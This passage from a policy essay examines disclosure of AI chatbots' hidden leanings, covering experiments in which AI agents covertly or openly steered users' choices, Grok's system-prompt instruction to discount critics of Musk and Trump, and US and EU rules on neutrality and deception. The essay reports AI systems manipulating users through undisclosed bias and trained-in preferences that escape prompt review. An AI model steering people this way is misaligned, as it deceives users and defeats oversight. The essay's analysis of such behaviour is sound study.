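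The amount of exposure probably explains much of the difference. The analysts couldn't finish their task without making the four choices, and according to KIberblick the agent stated its preference before they had taken a position in 77% of cases. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot had to wait for someone to bring up an economic policy. The 21-point shift after a single open conversation shows that people's views on the policy could change. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

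Prior opinions matter too. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and many probably had no view on the right measure of yield until the agent suggested one. The covert political chatbot had to overcome a view that people already held. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) suggests that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the hidden bias doesn't clash with their own. Neither experiment tested this directly, but both results are consistent with it.

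"Undisclosed" also means different things in the two studies. Claude Code argued openly for its option, but the analysts didn't know that the option had been chosen by a coin flip. In the other experiment, the attempt to persuade was covert. The outcomes aren't comparable either. An analyst can choose a measure for a report due within the hour without a lasting change of belief, and the effects of persuasion tend to fade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

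Both numbers should be treated with caution. The Anthropic experiment used one task with synthetic data and an agent explicitly instructed to take sides, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Velez and colleagues tested one policy area, and their chatbot pushed each person away from the view that person already held. A provider with a consistent slant would push everyone in the same direction, so its effects on public opinion would be less likely to cancel out.

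A hidden bias in a general-purpose chatbot may not matter much, then, for a resident who already has an opinion on rent control. It could matter much more for an analyst evaluating the policy for the city. The analyst has to decide whether to measure the rents of sitting tenants or the supply of rental housing, and the conclusion may depend on that choice. If an agent suggests one measure and gives a sensible reason, few readers of the final report will learn that there was an alternative.

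Publishing the system prompt would reveal such a lean only if someone had written it into the prompt. In a check that KIberblick describes, an agent with no assigned lean still chose the same five options in 91% of its runs. These preferences presumably came from training, so the agent would steer analysts toward the same options even with an empty prompt. To disclose this kind of lean, a provider has to run the same task many times and publish how often the model picks each option.

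### Fluent answers and published scores

Gulati and Oliver argue that transparency has little to do with why people trust chatbots. They attribute that trust to fluent language, human-like social cues, quick and consistent replies, and a product that is easy to use and gets things done. Disclosing error rates or data practices could therefore reduce trust by weakening an impression of competence that users never checked. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson who works for the company that deploys it.

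Their paper draws on earlier research and contains no new experiment, so it doesn't establish the relative size of these influences, but the general claim is believable. Costello and colleagues' participants put more trust in the chatbot that was misleading them, and in Caoui's analysis of blind votes, a tentative tone made an answer less attractive. The salesperson comparison goes too far for most uses. When a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, for example, the user and the company want much the same thing. The comparison fits better where the company earns money from the user's decisions, as with advertising.

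If trust comes mainly from fluency and usefulness, publishing a prompt is a weak way to win consumers, but it can still inform them. When Costello and colleagues instructed a model to provide only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell dramatically. A user can't tell from one smooth, confident answer whether the model has such an instruction, but a published prompt can show it.

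Evaluation results could serve the same purpose, but none of these experiments showed people a provider's test scores, so they provide no evidence that publishing a score for political even-handedness makes people trust a chatbot more or choose it over another. I don't expect a large effect on consumers, because several leading products score in the nineties and few people know what a difference of a few points means.

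An experiment could let people choose between two chatbots after seeing no score, a headline score, or a headline score with the worst topics listed. It should vary whether the score comes from the provider or an outside evaluator, and track which chatbot people use over the next month. It should also show people a bad score for the chatbot they already use. If they ignore it, publishing good scores is unlikely to win many of them over.

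### Who has to read a disclosure

Users benefit directly from disclosure only if they see it, understand it and change how they use the answers. The British experiment suggests that they can do this when the message is short, relevant and on the screen at the right moment. A long prompt on a separate page will rarely meet those conditions, so I would give this direct benefit little weight for general-purpose chatbots.

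Journalists, researchers and professional buyers can read the text on behalf of everyone else. A small number of readers can be enough to catch a bad edit, even if they are too few to change average trust. Suppose 500 people read each new version of a prompt, and each has a 1% chance of noticing a loaded instruction. If they read independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is over 99%. The real figure would be lower because readers tend to miss the same things, such as an instruction that sounds like ordinary politeness.

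This worked in the Grok cases. When users' complaints led to the removal of the February 2025 instruction, everyone who asked Grok a relevant question could benefit, including people who had never heard of system prompts. But even if a newspaper exposes a slant, the provider may not correct it and users may not leave.

Providers might also behave better because they expect outsiders to read their system prompts, even if nobody ever finds a problem. Lasser imagines companies turning their stated values into system prompts for all their agents. Reading those prompts would show whether the instructions reflect the claims about responsibility on the company's website, and might become the most revealing compliance check. She also points out that companies could avoid this scrutiny by training a preference into the model, where it is much harder to see.

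There is little evidence that publishing system prompts makes companies write them more carefully. xAI's promise to publish its prompts didn't prevent Grok's failures of July 2025. Comparing companies wouldn't show whether publication has this effect, because careful companies may be more willing to publish. An auditor could learn more by comparing prompts within one company. At Anthropic, for example, the auditor could check whether questionable instructions are more common in the unpublished Claude Code prompt than in the published prompt for the Claude apps. The products do different jobs, so the auditor would have to compare similar kinds of instruction.

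Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results also show an awkward incentive. The campaign lost goodwill when people saw its instructions, while an equally manipulative campaign that didn't disclose its instructions lost none. A provider in the first campaign's position could drop the instruction, which is the outcome we want, or stop publishing. Voluntary disclosure puts pressure on the worst providers only if buyers and journalists treat a failure to publish as a bad sign, since ordinary users mostly won't notice it.

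Scrutiny by a few expert readers looks like the most promising approach for general-purpose chatbots, and it may also lead providers to behave better. Direct warnings make more sense for chatbots with a declared purpose, such as a campaign's canvasser or a company's sales assistant.

### How a provider could test its own disclosure

A provider can show a disclosure to a random half of its users or volunteers and compare them with the rest. It shouldn't rely on asking people whether the disclosure affected them. Turner (2026) draws this lesson in *AI advice and expert judgment* from the analysts who repeated Claude's arguments without mentioning Claude. The Transmitter describes an older example in which estate agents relied on manipulated listing prices as heavily as students did, but largely denied the influence, which the students admitted.

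These measures would be more informative:

- Recall, minus false recall. In the British experiment, 79.1% of people who saw the aim and instructions remembered them, but so did 1.4% of those who saw only the label. The disclosure therefore accounts for about 78 points.
- Prediction. Ask people how the chatbot will handle ten new questions, for example whether it will take a side on rent control. If readers of the prompt get seven right and everyone else gets six, the text has taught them little.
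- Response to good and bad prompts. Show some volunteers a fair prompt and others a loaded one. If trust falls by 2 points for the fair prompt and 12 for the loaded one, people are telling them apart. If it falls by 7 for both, the disclosure has only made them nervous.
- Acceptance of right and wrong answers. Give volunteers a set of answers that includes known errors, and record which ones they accept or check, with and without the disclosure.
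- Resistance to a random lean. Repeat the Anthropic experiment with a notice that the agent favours one option. Besides counting how often people follow it, count how often they ask for the case against. In the original, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions.
- Later behaviour. Check a month afterwards whether people still use the product, and for which tasks. Someone who keeps using it for code but consults other sources on housing policy may have understood the disclosure very well.
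- Corrections from outside. Count the problems that outsiders found in the published text, how many of them staff had missed, and how long each took to fix.

The last measure needs no experiment and is the only one on the list that captures the work of journalists and researchers. But a low count could mean either that the prompt is sound or that nobody is reading it. The provider could find out which by paying a few outsiders to review a test version with a biased instruction hidden in it.

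Small effects require large samples. With about 500 people per group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could measure a difference of 6.8 points with a standard error of about 1.2. To measure an effect one-tenth as large with the same relative precision, a provider would need 100 times as many people, or about 50,000 per group. Most academics couldn't recruit that many, but a company with millions of users easily could.

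The provider should also decide in advance what counts as success. A team that looks only at average trust will be tempted to withdraw any disclosure that lowers it, including one that helps users spot wrong answers.

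## Meeting government demands for neutrality and disclosure

Providers can usually withdraw a disclosure that makes users trust them less, but governments now require some disclosures and are considering others. As of December 2026, providers must tell users in the European Union that they are dealing with an AI, and those that sell language models to US federal agencies must accept contract terms on neutrality. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has also proposed treating some hidden editorial choices as deception. Neither the EU nor the US has a general law that requires providers to publish their chatbots' system prompts.

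### Selling to American agencies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

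That last condition lets vendors comply through disclosure. The order told the White House budget office to let vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. This option applies only to the neutrality principle. A vendor that disclosed an instruction to deny a well-established fact would be transparent, but its model would still fail the truth-seeking principle.

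The neutrality principle, read literally, covers conservative instructions as much as progressive ones. But the order's examples of ideology, which include critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism, all come from the progressive side, so a vendor can guess that an agency will look for progressive instructions first.

The budget office issued its implementing memorandum, M-26-04, on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies have to write the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. At a minimum, they should obtain four things from a vendor:

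- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which describes how the developer built and tested the product
- guidance for end users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that needs more information can ask what the developer did during and after training, how the model performed on bias tests, what controls the customer gets, and what a reseller has changed. Agencies would normally request a system prompt at this second level, so only some vendors will have to show theirs. The memorandum sets no passing score for neutrality. That is probably wise, since slant scores depend heavily on test conditions, and a fixed passing score would reward vendors for finding a lenient test.

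If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. However, FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment to the FTC from a national security think tank, points out that agencies can't inspect training datasets or retrieval pipelines, because procurement has no reporting requirement for them. A vendor could disclose an unobjectionable prompt and still make its editorial choices through search ranking.

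Vendors have little legal ground to contest the principles, because a government can generally choose what it buys. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups that strongly oppose the FTC's proposal, accept that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government procures. They are more worried about uneven treatment. The Department of Defense awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok's MechaHitler posts. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "radical left" and "woke". That dispute was also about the military's use of Claude, so it doesn't test the neutrality rules in isolation, but it suggests that good documentation won't protect a vendor from a political decision.

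The order also barely addresses what agencies do with a model after buying it. America.gov's chatbot stopped answering questions about who won the 2020 election, which is hard to reconcile with truth-seeking. But if officials added that restriction themselves, the vendors probably didn't break their contracts.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The order on procurement stated that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private marketplace. A year later, the FTC proposed something close to such regulation. The FTC (2026) argued, when it announced its draft policy statement on 1 July 2026, that companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct. Trump had ordered the statement in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, with a 90-day deadline,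 according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

The test for deception comes from a policy letter that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. It has three parts:

1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer decides.

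The FTC finds the representation in advertising slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion". It concludes that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, the best output that technology and resources allow, so consumers reasonably expect answers without hidden objectives. As evidence that the stakes are high, the FTC cites a Forbes column according to which over 90% of users don't check the answers they get. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC's textbook case is a company that trains its model to correct what the developers consider "historical injustices" in the facts without telling users. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes another of the FTC's examples, a company that changes outputs in response to political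 or public pressure.

Hallucinations, which are errors caused by technical limitations, don't count as deception by themselves. The FTC also accepts that a chatbot has several aims. IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* quotes a passage on users who expect a balance of "succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives", or who ask for something entertaining and untrue.

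A company can keep an unexpected objective and avoid liability by disclosing it. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) requires the company to make clear that it is prioritising objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect. A line in the terms of service is not enough. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the more the disclosure conflicts with users' expectations, the more persistent and prominent it has to be. Such a disclosure is much closer to the warning card that made British participants harder to persuade than to a system prompt published on a web page.

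The most ambitious part of the proposal is the FTC's conclusion that federal law "impliedly preempts" a Colorado law against discrimination by automated systems. This means that federal law overrides the state law where the two conflict, even though Congress never wrote a provision saying so. The FTC argues that a law like Colorado's could push developers to distort accurate outputs to make results more even across groups, and that doing this without telling consumers deceives them.

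The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on 31 August 2026, a month after comments closed, and showed no corrections. Providers should check docket FTC-2026-0859 before treating any of the wording as settled policy. Opponents have so far made their case mainly in comments, since a court has little to review in a proposal that creates no duties. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a joint comment with 20 other attorneys general, including Colorado's.

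### Whether hidden steering deceives consumers

The FTC's case is strongest when a company writes an instruction that contradicts a specific promise it has made. xAI markets Grok as truth-seeking, but in February 2025 Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Someone who asked Grok about misinformation would surely have wanted to know that, and few users would have found out on their own. A duty to disclose the instruction would still let the company keep it. The America First Policy Institute, which wants Congress to make companies publish their system specifications, states the principle well when it says that the government shouldn't set a model's "ideological dial" but that people deserve to know where it is set.

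Much of this rests on ordinary consumer law. FDD compares it to the FTC's endorsement rules, which require reviewers to disclose hidden connections to the seller. Sayyed (2026) criticizes the proposal overall in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, but agrees that a company's motive is irrelevant, that fine print doesn't correct a misleading impression, and that consumers who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know about objectives they wouldn't expect.

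Sayyed mainly objects that the FTC treats such cases as a promise by the whole industry. Under the 1983 policy, the FTC has to find a representation, and if an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement, the agency needs outside evidence that consumers understood the advertisement that way. "Like an expert in your pocket" is the kind of vague boast that consumer law normally ignores. The fact-checking figure shows that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the models.

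A survey could supply the missing evidence. Suppose researchers show 1,000 people a chatbot's real advertisement and another 1,000 a version without the slogan, then ask both groups how the chatbot chooses its news sources. If 45% of the first group and 30% of the second answer that it has no political preference, the slogan accounts for the 15-point difference, which the FTC could use as evidence of an implied claim. The other 30% would believe this even without the slogan. To protect them, the FTC would have to argue that the company's silence is misleading, and its policy lets it presume what consumers believe in only some such cases.

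Sayyed also objects that the proposal is selective. Its examples of wrongful steering include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the law doesn't protect. All of these can steer a chatbot away from what the user asked for. The FTC could probably defend part of the distinction, because people are more likely to expect a chatbot to refuse help with hacking than to have a hidden political aim. But it would need to show that people have these expectations, and it would have to treat a hidden conservative aim the same way.

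Many questions also have no single accurate answer from which a company could depart. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build these systems and what "accurate" means. If a user asks whether a city should adopt rent control, a regulator could check a figure on housing supply in the answer, but it couldn't measure how far the answer fell short of "the best output".

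Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to things someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it identified or avoided the data it said it would avoid. This version would still have covered Grok's instruction if xAI had promised to weigh all sources. It would also give providers a rule they could follow, which the draft doesn't. In a footnote, the FTC concedes that the exact line "may be difficult to draw".

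### The free speech objection

The three advocacy groups want the FTC to withdraw the statement altogether. They note that a developer can't avoid making editorial choices, and argue that these choices are expression, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government interference.

The groups rely mainly on Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social networks could moderate posts. The Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's speech, and that the government may not correct the balance of private expression. The groups add that a federal court has protected search results and the Supreme Court has protected video games, even though a game's output depends on the player.

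If a chatbot's editorial choices are protected, the FTC's standard is legally vulnerable, because officials can't apply an accuracy test without reading the answers and deciding which are right. The groups think the proposal's one-sided examples make this worse by marking one side of a political debate as suspect. They ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers, which few American lawyers would defend. An agency would declare that newspapers claim to report the truth, that readers rely on this, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its coverage or carry a permanent disclaimer.

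In the groups' view, the FTC's offer of disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because a company would have to say that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court let the state require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in a lawyer's advertising. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), it refused to apply that lenient rule to a notice about abortion services that California required of clinics opposed to abortion. A company can therefore be made to state facts about its product, but the statement about ideology is more like a confession of belief.

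The groups' last point is the most useful for a regulator. They suggest that a law requiring companies to disclose their system prompts might survive a legal challenge, because the text already exists and a company wouldn't have to write anything new, take sides or adopt the government's description of its values. They are more doubtful about compulsory test scores, because current benchmarks often don't measure what they are supposed to.

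This argument about existing text is plausible but incomplete, because newspapers' internal style guides also already exist, and a law forcing their publication would face a serious legal challenge. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social networks to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The court objected that companies would have to recast their policies in the state's terms. Publishing a prompt word for word avoids that problem, but a court could still decide that the prompt is editorial material rather than a fact about a product.

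The argument also applies only to written text. To disclose a preference that came from training, a provider would have to describe test results, which is new speech about a contested matter.

### What courts have yet to decide

The Supreme Court did not rule on AI in Moody. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the decision but asked, "And what about AI, which is rapidly evolving?" If a platform lets a language model decide which posts to remove, it is unclear whether a human with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice. Chatbots raise a further difficulty because they produce sentences that nobody at the company chose or read, rather than arranging posts that people wrote, as a social network does.

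Lower courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, declined at that early stage to hold that it was. A provider's written instructions look easier to protect than any particular answer, because people at the company wrote them. Users may also have their own right to receive the answers, whether or not the chatbot has speech rights. The International Center for Law & Economics faults the FTC's statement for largely avoiding these questions and thinks it needs substantial revision.

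Constitutional protection wouldn't excuse fraud. If a provider advertises that its chatbot has no political instructions but its system prompt contains several, the FTC can act on the false advertisement without deciding whether the instructions are speech. The practical dispute is about companies that have made no such claim.

### State laws and a nonbinding statement

*R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) comes from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that shares the FTC's dislike of state AI laws. More than 1,800 AI-related bills are pending across the country, mostly in the states. The comment argues that a company can't build fifty versions of one chatbot, so strict rules in California or New York can end up governing everyone. But it warns that the FTC's proposal opens a "Pandora's Box", and it rejects what it calls "algorithmic speech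 policing". It recommends that the agency deal narrowly with state interference in interstate commerce while Congress writes a national framework. R Street supports preemption, but it is asking the FTC to drop the theory on which the agency's preemption claim depends.

That claim is weak in any case. As Sayyed points out, a company can obey a state law and tell users that it does, and the FTC accepts that such a disclosure changes what users expect. The two laws conflict only if the state forbids the disclosure. Courts also give limited weight to an opinion on preemption that an agency issues without formal rulemaking. The communications regulator had tried to base an order against the internet provider Comcast partly on a policy statement, and a federal appeals court threw the order out in 2010.

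Colorado's revised law is also narrower than the dispute suggests. From 1 January 2027 it will cover automated tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as housing, jobs, loans and insurance, and it excludes systems not intended for those uses. It will cover a tool that screens tenants but probably not a chatbot that explains rent control. PPC Land reports that the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation. It also reports that in April 2026, after xAI sued, a federal court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the original law or any amendment until rulemaking finishes and the court rules on the constitutional challenge. That order may not last, so providers of screening tools should still prepare for January 2027.

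A policy statement can influence companies without binding them. An FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court, and the three advocacy groups fear that providers will adjust their chatbots to avoid one. For a first case of deception, the FTC normally obtains an order telling the company to stop, and large fines follow only if the company breaks that order. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal with the agency's 1978 plan to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

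### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design their chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

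Article 50 also requires synthetic content to be marked, and requires disclosure when AI wrote a published text on a matter of public interest. The disclosure rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. None of these rules requires companies to tell users what instructions a chatbot has received. Even a housing advice chatbot built to argue against rent control would need only a notice that it is an AI.

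Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers, among other things, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the EU's AI Office can request it. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but an ordinary editorial preference is unlikely to meet that threshold.

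Article 50 is easy to obey and enforce because it requires disclosure of a fact that nobody disputes. The FTC's proposal aims to cover the editorial choices that matter to users, which would require officials to decide what counts as ideological. A duty to publish the system prompt would be a middle option, but neither the EU nor the US requires companies to disclose their prompts to the public.

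### One assistant under each set of rules

Suppose a provider uses its system prompt to instruct its assistant to prefer twelve named outlets on news and public policy, and to cite others only when none of the twelve covers the subject. The provider advertises "balanced answers from across the web". When a user asks about rent control, the assistant cites a national newspaper on housing supply and leaves out a survey of evictions by a tenants' union.

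| Rules | What the provider has to do about the twelve outlets | Would an ordinary user learn of the preference? |
|---|---|---|
| US procurement | Disclose or remove the preference if it is an ideological judgement | No, although users in the agency might |
| Section 5, as the FTC has usually applied it | Make the advertisement true | Only if the provider describes the preference to correct the advertisement |
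| The FTC's proposal | Give prominent and lasting notice if users wouldn't expect the preference | Probably |
| Colorado's law, from 2027 | Nothing, unless the assistant influences decisions such as who gets a flat | No |
| Article 50 | Nothing | No |

For a federal agency, the provider's reason for choosing the twelve outlets matters. If the provider chose them for their record on corrections, it can argue that the list serves truth-seeking, but if it chose them for their politics, it has to remove the list or make it readily accessible to users. Even if the list is disclosed, the assistant's answers could fail the truth-seeking principle if all twelve outlets ignored strong evidence about evictions.

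The advertisement is the provider's most immediate problem with the FTC. "From across the web" is a checkable claim, and it is misleading whether or not the FTC finalises its proposal. The provider can fix this by changing the slogan. The current slogan would cause a similar problem in Europe, where general consumer law prohibits misleading claims and omissions.

Under the proposal, a new slogan might not be enough, because the FTC could argue that people expect any assistant to search without favouring particular sources. The agency made a similar argument in February 2026, when, according to the Cato Institute, it warned Apple News that its selection of stories could deceive users. The provider could respond with a notice beside its news answers: "We prefer twelve news outlets. See the list." Sayyed and the three advocacy groups would probably regard that as a factual disclosure. The government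 would find it much harder to require a notice that read "We put our political aims ahead of accuracy", which would be false if the provider had chosen the outlets for their reliability. The draft doesn't make clear whether the FTC would accept the first notice.

If the FTC ordered the provider to change the list itself, the provider would have a good constitutional defence, because choosing among other people's articles is closer to what the Court protected in Moody than composing an answer is. The defence would be weaker if three of the twelve outlets had paid for their place. Payment is a plain commercial fact, and both American and European consumer law already restrict hidden advertising.

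If the list were moved from the prompt into the search system, an agency that requested only the prompt would not see it, and a law that required disclosure only of prompts would not cover it. But users would receive the same answers, so the advertisement would be just as misleading, and the FTC could demand the ranking rules in an investigation.

A provider that sells in all these markets could meet most of the demands by publishing the list, correcting the advertisement and putting the short notice beside its news answers. It should also record its reasons for choosing each outlet when it makes the choice. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) similarly advises companies to check that their public claims match what their models are designed to do, and to document decisions about steering. A dated note that an outlet corrects its errors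 promptly would be useful evidence for an agency or a court, and much more convincing than reasons written only after an investigator asked for them.
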